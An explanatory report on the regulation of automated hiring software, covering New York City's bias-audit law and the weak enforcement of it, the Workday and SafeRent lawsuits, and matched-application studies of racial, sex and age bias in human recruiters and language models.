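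Acting as job seekers, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes. They recorded anything that might be an audit report or a notice, and the researchers removed the false positives. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The team also contacted the employers through Consumer Reports to find what the students had missed, and obtained two more audit reports this way.

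| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Just under 5% of the employers (18) had published an audit report, and about 3% had published a notice. Only 11 had published both in a form that met the law as the researchers understood it. The 18 employers that posted an audit had presumably concluded that the law applied to them, yet at least seven of them had no adequate notice that the students could find.

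Even the trained students often failed to find the documents within half an hour, after clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of notices and 19 in search of audits. Some employers put the documents in a page footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or among diversity statements and privacy policies. When the students thought they had found an audit report, they were right 31% of the time. An ordinary applicant who hasn't heard of the law would do worse.

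None of the audit reports found explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply, and only three of the notices mentioned what types of data the employer collected. Some apparent notices were statements that the employer did not use automated hiring tools, or did not rely on them alone. An employer that doesn't rely on a tool alone can still be covered by the law, which applies if the tool's score counts for more than any other criterion.

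### Why a missing report doesn't prove a violation

According to Wright and colleagues, the lack of a visible report from 95% of the employers does not show that they all broke the law. An employer with no visible report might not use such a tool, or might use one without having heard of the law. It might have decided that its tool's score doesn't carry enough weight for the law to apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have withheld bad results. It might also have sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page that the students didn't find. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but outsiders can't tell which.

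The researchers call this lack of public knowledge "null compliance". The term doesn't mean that any employer broke the law. Someone searching the web can count the employers that visibly comply, but can't tell how many violate the law without knowing how many it covers.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but the researchers could not check how any of them used its software. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. A count of published reports would not capture this effect.

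The results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants, because the employers in the sample recruit at Cornell and mostly offer professional jobs. The search also took place within months of the law's start, when auditing firms were new and employers were still working out what to do. Some employers have probably published reports since.

The contents of the reports give better grounds for suspicion. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

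An employer with a bad audit result has a motive to hide it. Publishing the result gives applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case that could cost far more than the city's fines, which start at $500 or less and apply only if somebody notices the missing report. The interviews don't prove that many employers are suppressing reports, and auditors may remember their worst cases best. Still, the published ratios probably make hiring software look fairer than it is, so they are not a reliable guide to its fairness in general.

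Across the published reports, auditors left out 20% of the impact ratios under the 2% rule, which lets them exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups. The rule is statistically reasonable for a single report, but the same groups can fall below 2% at one employer after another, and the public then never learns how the tools affect them.

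Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. The law would then cover more tools that make little difference to the outcome, which would cost employers money. But if a report were missing, a regulator that knew the employer used scoring software could ask for the audit without first investigating how recruiters weighed the score.

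### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited the DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results on 2 December 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures and tested its complaint system by using it. The fullest account of the audit is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for the consultancy DCI.

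The DCWP had received two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason may be that complaints did not get through. The auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's general hotline, as members of the public with a complaint about such a tool. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the calls did not appear in the city's system as complaints about hiring tools. The DCWP's website also gave no clear instructions for making such complaints.

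The figure of two counts only the complaints that reached the agency. The calls show that some people who knew about the law and tried to use it may have failed, but not how many genuine complaints were lost.

The DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. None of these violations has been proved, and one company could account for several, so the finding does not show that 17 of the 32 broke the law. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by close calls. The DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which was available to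 give technical advice.

The choice of companies was arguably a bigger weakness than the quality of the review. The DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of those with published bias audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review could therefore find flaws in published audits, but it could not identify companies that used a scoring tool without publishing an audit.

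In June 2025, before the audit came out, the DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the agency preferred an "education-first approach" and had not received a significant number of complaints.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It agreed to:

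- publish clear instructions for complaints, train its staff and track each complaint from start to finish;
- consult the technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly;
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year;
- use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents in its investigations.

The agency declined to research why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it might look into some. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because the agency's evidence came from a complaint line that lost most of the test calls and a review of companies that had already published audits, neither of which could have revealed widespread non-compliance.

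### Why complaints rarely come

A better hotline would help people who want to complain, but the applicant with the garbled CV would first have to know that the employer used an automated hiring tool and that the city regulates such tools. She would then have to search the employer's website for an audit and a notice, find neither, and guess that the law still applied to the employer.

Employers control whether applicants get the notice that could lead them to complain. An employer that posts nothing breaks more of the law than one that posts a notice but publishes a poor audit, yet it is less likely to hear from the city because its applicants are less likely to know they have grounds to complain. Complaints therefore can't show an agency where this kind of violation is most common.

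Relying on complaints is sensible for many consumer laws because people can see the harm. A customer who can't cancel a subscription knows it, and her complaint directs a small staff to a real problem with little effort on their part. Job applicants may not know that a hiring tool screened them out, so the agency would do better to look for leads that don't depend on them. Inspecting employers at random would waste much of the staff's time on companies that use no scoring software.

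Regulators have ways to find employers that use these tools. The ICO found some partly through vendors' publicity, and the Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for companies that sold or used them. The DCWP could ask each employer it found this way for its audit, its notice and an account of how it uses the scores. An employer that claimed the law didn't apply to it would then have to explain why to the DCWP, which could test the claim.

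Sources disagree about whether the DCWP has the power to do this. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no proactive investigatory powers. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's audit found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used it. The law's text supports the Comptroller's reading. It lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations without requiring a complaint first. It doesn't specify how the agency should gather evidence, but asking an employer for documents that it must publish anyway requires no unusual power.

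### New leadership and new proposals in 2026

The DCWP took a more aggressive approach to enforcement in 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. His commissioner, Sam Levine, had led consumer protection at the FTC. By April, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess how they comply with the city's rules. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the agency has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. It advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

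These are law firms' warnings to clients, and law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent. The priorities WilmerHale lists mostly concern consumers, such as personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, although they include algorithmic decision-making. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet, but warned employers not to assume they were safe. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine set out a strategy in the autumn that emphasised enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for such enforcement, and the new research staff could do the kind of search that the agency declined to do in 2025.

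New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the DCWP. The bill was then before a committee. According to Hoodline, the office would run an online complaint portal, educate the public and recommend enforcement, covering housing and credit as well as jobs.

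With the portal, people would not have to use the hotline, and public education might make more applicants aware of the law. But neither the bill nor the study would require employers to tell rejected applicants that software had screened them out.

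## Lawsuits by applicants who could not see how they were screened

A rejected applicant who sues can make the other side hand over evidence that she could not get under any notice law, but she must first file a complaint based on what she could see from outside. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports little litigation over hiring software, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use it. In one of the few cases, a woman exposed an age limit in an employer's software by applying twice. In another, *Mobley v. Workday*, the two sides still disagree after nearly four years in court about whether the software scored the plaintiffs.

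### An age limit in the software

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2020 a woman over 55 applied with her real birth date, and the company rejected her. She applied again with a later birth date, changed nothing else, and got an offer of an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued the company in 2022. It alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

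iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but settled in August 2023 for $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 rejected applicants. That is less than $1,830 each on average, but it went to people who had probably never suspected the age limit, because one applicant had tested it.

Many reports called this the EEOC's first AI discrimination case. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that an employer does not need AI to reject applicants by age when it already knows their birth dates. The ICO does not count a fixed filter like the alleged one as a "decision", but discrimination law still applies to it.

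The second application was good evidence because the form asked for a birth date and the software applied a fixed rule to it. The same test would often fail with a scoring model. If a later birth date raised an applicant's score from 0.47 to 0.49 and the cutoff was 0.50, she would get the same rejection email both times.

### Proving discrimination from results

If the EEOC's allegation was true, somebody had put those ages into the software, which is intentional discrimination. Most scoring software has no such explicit rule, so applicants usually rely on disparate impact. Under this theory, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended that. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin lists what a plaintiff must do:

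1. show a significant disparate impact on a protected group;
2. identify the specific practice or selection criterion at issue;
3. show that the practice caused the disparity.

The employer can still defend the practice. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex among other traits, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. In age cases, it only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier.

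In the running example, the gap between the men's and women's pass rates would give a rejected woman a good start on a lawsuit, but she has only her rejection email. She doesn't know how many women applied, which software the employer used, or whether the gap arose at the cutoff or later.

Courts make some allowance for applicants who could not see how they were screened. An applicant's allegations need only be plausible at first, and she can then look for proof through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial.

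### *Mobley v. Workday*: suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. The plaintiffs argue that his CV could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). He sued in February 2023. Judge Lin dismissed his original complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it.

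The jobs were at Workday's customers, which was an obstacle because federal discrimination law binds employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she found it plausible that employers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing applicants to Workday, which would make it their agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims continue.

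Under this ruling, a vendor is not an agent if its software only applies criteria the employer chose. Lin compared such software to a spreadsheet an employer uses to sort applicants by age. By that reasoning, a vendor that supplied a blank age filter would probably not be liable for the ages its customer entered.

Being able to sue the vendor is especially useful to people who can't see how an employer screened them. Mobley knew that all of the 100-odd employers he applied to used Workday, but not which of them had used AI on his application.

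### Finding applicants who could join

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can join by signing up. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday argued that its software makes no recommendations, so nobody could qualify to join.

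Lin disagreed, citing a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or the feature can't produce a score. She held that an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, but left open whether one rated "good" could too. The same question would arise for the 140 unread applicants in the running example if the software rated them "good".

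Members don't have to prove that they would have got the job. They can seek an order stopping the practice if discriminatory software denied them an equal chance to compete and they intend to apply through Workday again. They may have to show more to get damages.

Mobley's lawyers still had to find these people. They proposed letting applicants pick employers from a list of Workday's customers, HR Dive reports, but Workday objected that this would harm its customers and its competitive position. Lin acknowledged in a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that disclosing the list could harm Workday. Her *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) instead required applicants to type in the employers they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. An outside administrator would check their answers against a confidential list of employers that had used the AI features.

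The plaintiffs had to pay to advertise the case on social media and could not use Workday's platform to do it. Employers would learn the names of applicants who joined, which may have deterred people who still hoped to work for them. The deadline to join was 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

More than 15,000 people joined the collective. Workday had earlier warned of hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs, but that estimate ignored the limits in the collective's definition. Even if only 10 million people qualified, 15,000 would be 0.15% of them.

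### Did the software score the 15,000?

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the collective. It argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the members (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). If Judge Lin agrees, the members could sue again, but only individually (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

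The administrator's check did not settle this. It established whether someone had applied to an employer that had used an AI feature since September 2020, but not whether the feature was on for that job or what it reported. The plaintiffs must prove the rest, mostly with records that other companies hold:

| What a member must show | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|
| She was 40 or over and applied through Workday | The applicant |
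| The employer used an AI feature | Workday and the employer |
| The feature assessed her application | The employer, or Workday with the employer's consent |
| The result was not a recommendation | The employer, or Workday with the employer's consent |
| The employer received the result, or Workday rejected her automatically | The employer, and possibly Workday |

Workday hosts the applicants' data and confirmed in 2025 that it could look up someone's Candidate Skills Match score if the employer consented. Its contracts also let it access the data under a court order. But on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Workday did not legally control the data because it had no right to obtain them from its customers on demand, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing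 And Applicant Data*. The plaintiffs could subpoena the employers, but some employers they approached told them to ask Workday.

The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly responsible for the missing evidence. They received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but had not subpoenaed anyone outside Workday by mid-January. In an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The scores may therefore exist even though the plaintiffs have not obtained them.

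Beeler also let Workday withhold its bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. According to Maatman and colleagues, Beeler held that referring to the tests outside the lawsuit did not oblige Workday to disclose them.

#### The 112 employers and the other 500

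Workday also says that, of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs report being rejected or hearing nothing back from employers in both groups. Workday implies that the features don't explain the rejections.

This comparison seriously weakens any argument that a rejection shows AI was involved. In 2024, the number and speed of Mobley's rejections helped make his claim plausible. But if employers without the AI features also reject people or never reply, applicants can't tell from those outcomes which employers used the features. Even a rejection within an hour could come from a simple yes-or-no filter.

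The comparison is much weaker evidence that the features treat older applicants fairly. Suppose 4% of older applicants get an interview at employers with the features off, and 2% at employers with them on. Someone who applied for five jobs of each kind would have an 82% chance of getting no interviews from the employers with the features off, and a 90% chance of getting none from those with them on. Most people would therefore report only rejection or silence from both groups of employers, even though the features halved their chances of an interview. People who keep getting rejected are also more likely to join such a lawsuit.

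A proper test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off. Workday says the data from discovery don't include ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right, the age claim has a serious gap, even if the software scored all 15,000 people.

### The plaintiffs' case for suing as a group

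The plaintiffs argue that the question of discrimination can be decided once for the whole collective. In *Plaintiff Derek L. Mobley’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification*, filed in 2025, Mobley maintained that he and the others who had joined were in a similar position to the rest of the collective. Lin provisionally accepted that Workday's AI system was a single policy whose effect on older applicants could be shown with statistics. Members might therefore not have to prove discrimination separately, but each would still have to show that the system assessed them.

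On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current workforces, which could reproduce existing biases. Workday disputes this, saying its tools assess only qualifications and its customers control how they sort and reject applicants. The plaintiffs also cite testimony by a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024. That figure does not measure how many applications the AI features scored.

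A class action would help people who don't know that software screened them, because it generally includes everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out. Federal age claims require people to opt in, but age claims under California law do not. On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin let the California claims proceed, even for applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. If she certifies the class, it could therefore still include older applicants who missed the March opt-in deadline.

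The June ruling also left in place a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen out people with disabilities, according to Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin had dismissed an earlier version in March. At the time, Bussing doubted in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that screening software could tell that an applicant had cancer or asthma. The revised complaint avoids that objection, because software could penalise an employment gap without identifying the illness behind it. Lin has not decided whether Workday's software does this.

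Workday's main objection to a class is that its tools and customers differ too much. Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each employer chooses which to use and how to configure them. Candidate Skills Match focuses on skills, while another feature, Spotlight, also considers location, experience and education, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. The objection is substantial because pooling results from different tools can hide a disparity or create a false one, as it can in New York City's bias audits. The plaintiffs could avoid some of the problem by analysing each feature separately, but they would need more data.

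Lin is due to hear both the class certification request and Workday's motion to break up the collective on 9 March 2027.

### *Louis v. SafeRent*: a score the applicant knew about

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. The management company told her that an outside screening service had turned her down. She offered references showing years of on-time rent payments, but the company replied that it did not accept appeals, and no one would change the result.

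In 2022, Louis and another tenant sued SafeRent, which produced the score. They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers, even though they pay much of a tenant's rent. They argued that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters because those renters were more likely to use vouchers.

SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled for about $2.3 million, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless an independent organisation validated the score. This protects later applicants who have never heard of SafeRent, but the settlement set no precedent on whether such scores are unlawful.

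### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government used to support these claims. When Workday tried to have Mobley's case dismissed, the EEOC backed him and cited guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026, arguing that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII.

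Neither document changes Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue on that basis. Seyfarth Shaw notes that employers no longer need to worry about the EEOC bringing disparate impact claims over hiring technology, but that they still face private lawsuits and state law.

Age claims are less secure. On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Bussing thought Workday's argument was weak, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that this part of the law does not protect applicants. Those decisions don't bind Lin, but an appeals court could still overturn her ruling.

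Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general jointly declared that disparate impact claims remain valid under state and federal law. Since January, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and Connecticut's ban on blaming the software took effect on 1 October. An applicant's protection now depends more on where she lives or, if Lin's reading of California law stands, on where the vendor operates.

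The EEOC could still bring the iTutorGroup case today, because it concerned an explicit age rule. Seyfarth Shaw expects the agency to prioritize charges of intentional discrimination that involve hiring technology. Applicants have lost federal help with software that has no such explicit rule, which is where they most need an investigator who can demand an employer's records before anyone sues.

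## Tests with matched applications and advertisements

A matched test submits applications that differ in only one trait and compares the outcomes. The woman who exposed the alleged age limit at iTutorGroup sent two applications with different dates of birth, and researchers run such tests with thousands of invented applicants. The method can reveal differences in treatment that no single applicant could detect. Campaigners used a similar method on Facebook's job advertisements, and in 2025 equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled against Facebook's owner, Meta, after complaints based on the results.

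### How the test works

A researcher writes a CV, copies it and changes a signal of one trait, such as a name that suggests race or sex, or a graduation year that suggests age. Education, experience and skills stay the same, or vary at random so that they balance out over many applications. The researcher then counts how many applications of each kind get a positive response, usually a call or an invitation to interview. If one kind does better, qualifications can't be the reason.

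Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For real American job postings, they created 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a distinctively Black or a distinctively White name. They showed each model one profile at a time and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave these answers:

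| Answers to the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for both names | 22,628 | 94.2% |
| Yes only to the White name | 953 | 4.0% |
| Yes only to the Black name | 443 | 1.8% |

Pairs with the same answer cancel out. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. To check whether chance could produce such a lopsided split, the researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different answers. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, the test statistic is:

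χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

If the model treated the two sets of names alike, a value above 3.84 would occur only about one time in twenty. Chance alone would almost never produce a value of 186, and the result held when the researchers accounted for using each posting four times.

An applicant who sent one matched pair of applications herself would learn almost nothing. The two applications would get different answers in about one of every 17 pairs, and nearly a third of those differences would be in the opposite direction to the overall gap. With a gap of this size, she would need roughly 500 pairs for even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result.

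### The human baseline

Biased software may still be no worse than the recruiters it replaces, so the tests need a human comparison. Kline, Rose and Walters provide the largest one in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, for which they sent more than 83,000 invented applications to jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names.

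The racial gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about one company in seven would show no gap or favour Black applicants, while about one in six would have a gap of 4 points or more. Men and women did about equally well on average, but this average hid discrimination in both directions. The sex gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies, and some companies favoured men while others favoured women, as J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* notes.

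This variety gives applicants some protection, because someone rejected by one biased employer can try another. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to about as often as they would be if employers decided independently. If many employers adopted the same software, applicants could lose that protection.

Neither analysis shows how much of the gap came from software. A matched application reveals only whether the employer responded, and the cause could be a scoring model, a recruiter or both. If a language model is tested directly, any gap comes from the model, but the test doesn't show what happens when an employer uses it in hiring.

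### Race and sex in language models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight developers. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, and its gap was nearly as large as the human one. The researchers say it was larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points after comparing applications for the same kind of job at the same employer. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant difference. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of models tested.

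The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex favoured women, and two showed no significant difference. A few of the models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Released | Share of candidates advanced in the race test | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 points for White names | 1.92 points for men |
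| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | Not significant | 5.80 points for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 points for Black names | 0.84 points for women |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | Not significant | 0.53 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 points for Black names | 0.67 points for women |

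Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations. Their evidence about newer models is strong, but their evidence about the older generation comes from a single model. They suspect that developers overcorrected when trying to remove bias. That would fit the results, but the experiment did not test it.

Most of these gaps are too small for a bias audit to flag. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, yet its impact ratio for White names would be about 0.93, well above the 0.8 threshold. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced only a quarter of candidates, so its 5.8-point gap gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79.

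The test is also a limited guide to real screening because the model advanced such a high share of candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo would have advanced about 910 of the 1,000 applicants in the running example, whereas the employer wanted 200. A stricter cutoff would affect different candidates, and the gap could grow, shrink or reverse.

### Age, and rejection by nearly every model

Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair, so a model that passed their tests could still discriminate against older applicants. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona varied age, race and sex together. They tested ten models that anyone can download, each from a different developer, on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree.

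In each trial, the researchers gave the model a vacancy and two candidates and asked which one to call for interview. One candidate stayed the same, while the other appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of Black or White, male or female, and younger or older. Graduation dates implied an age of 35 or less for the younger versions and 45 or more for the older ones. They ran every version 20 times, swapping the order of the candidates halfway through because models can favour whichever comes first. With ten vacancies per occupation, this came to 121,600 trials per model.

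All ten models chose older candidates less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. They tended to favour Black and female candidates, as most of the newer models did in the tests by Gao and colleagues, but the age gaps were generally larger. The age gaps are relevant to *Mobley v. Workday*, where the largest group of plaintiffs alleges age discrimination, although the experiment did not involve Workday's software.

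Bone and colleagues also tested each model as it was before post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Post-training lowered the callback rate for older candidates by 3.6 points on average, but the effect varied widely. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points, while two of the ten models became slightly more favourable to older candidates. Post-training also made the models better at choosing candidates whose experience, skills and degree matched the vacancy, so an employer would lose accuracy by going back to the earlier versions.

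Because all ten models judged the same candidates, the researchers could count how many were systemically excluded, meaning that at least nine of the models chose the other person more than half the time. The rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of that increase probably reflects better judgement, since good models should reject the same weak candidates. The difference by age is harder to justify, because older candidates had a rate of 20.1%, against 14.5% for equally qualified younger ones.

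An older applicant in that position could not avoid the problem by applying to an employer that used a different model. She would also be unlikely to work out why she was rejected, because ten rejections from ten companies would look to her like ten independent decisions.

### Why the tests disagree

These studies gave the models different tasks, and the task affects how large a bias appears. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score of every candidate with a certain kind of name. In a yes-or-no test where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model advances everyone above 0.50, the bonus changes the result for only 1% of those candidates. In a forced choice between two otherwise identical candidates, the same bonus decides every case.

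Test results also depend on how researchers signal a trait. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of equally qualified candidates and let them decline to choose. Models generally declined less often when a résumé made the candidate's race or sex explicit, for example by listing an award from a professional association for Black engineers, than when only the name suggested it. With explicit signals, the models picked White men over equally qualified rivals in 14% of comparisons, against an average of 24% for the other groups. A test that uses only names could miss part of this difference.

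Results also vary by model. The two Llama models in the table come from the same company and were released four months apart, but only the smaller one had a significant racial gap. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, most of the imbalance again disadvantaged White men, but OpenAI's GPT-5 chose all groups at nearly equal rates.

Models can differ more in how harshly they rate applicants overall than in how they treat different groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the "fast" and "slow" models that several companies offer. For a job in fraud, Google's fast Gemini model gave an average rating of 62.5 and its slow one 33.3. With ChatGPT's fast model, ratings of men and women for finance and HR jobs differed by a point or less, and none of the differences was statistically significant. If an employer kept the same cutoff when its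 vendor switched models, the switch could screen out far more people than any bias in the study.

The wording of the prompt could also change the results, though it seems to explain less of the disagreement. Castleman and colleagues got similar results with three versions of their instructions. Gao and colleagues used one prompt throughout and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some models can do before answering, so their results may not hold for employers who leave it on.

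Whether AI is biased in hiring, and against whom, therefore depends on the model and the task. Black applicants, White men and older people could each be at a disadvantage under some combination of the two. An applicant can't infer from her own race, sex or age whether a particular system disadvantaged her because of it, and an employer can learn little about one model from a test that found no bias in another.

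### Do the models pick the better candidate?

A system can treat every group equally by choosing at random, so Castleman and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify better-qualified candidates. They took 186 real job descriptions and used language models to write a résumé for each that met exactly the stated requirements. They made a stronger version by adding one, two or three of the employer's preferred qualifications, and a weaker version by removing the same number of required ones. In each resulting pair, one candidate had every qualification the other had and more, so the right answer didn't depend on a recruiter's opinion.

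| Difference between the candidates | Lowest share of correct choices | Highest share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| One qualification | 44% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 93% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Three qualifications | 73% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 99% (several models) |

Llama 3.3 70B was right 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance, but it rarely chose the worse candidate. About 94% of its errors were refusals to choose, and the median model's figure was 93%. If an employer sends both applications to a recruiter after a refusal, the refusal adds a few minutes. If the employer's software has to produce a complete ranking, it can't refuse, and something other than qualifications will determine the order.

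GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 90% of the pairs that differed by one qualification, depending on which model had written the résumés. Many applicants near a cutoff probably differ by about that much. In the running example, such mistakes could easily separate the applicants just above rank 200 from those just below it, or rank 60 from rank 61. This could happen without any bias against a protected group, in which case the applicants who lost out would have no claim under discrimination law.

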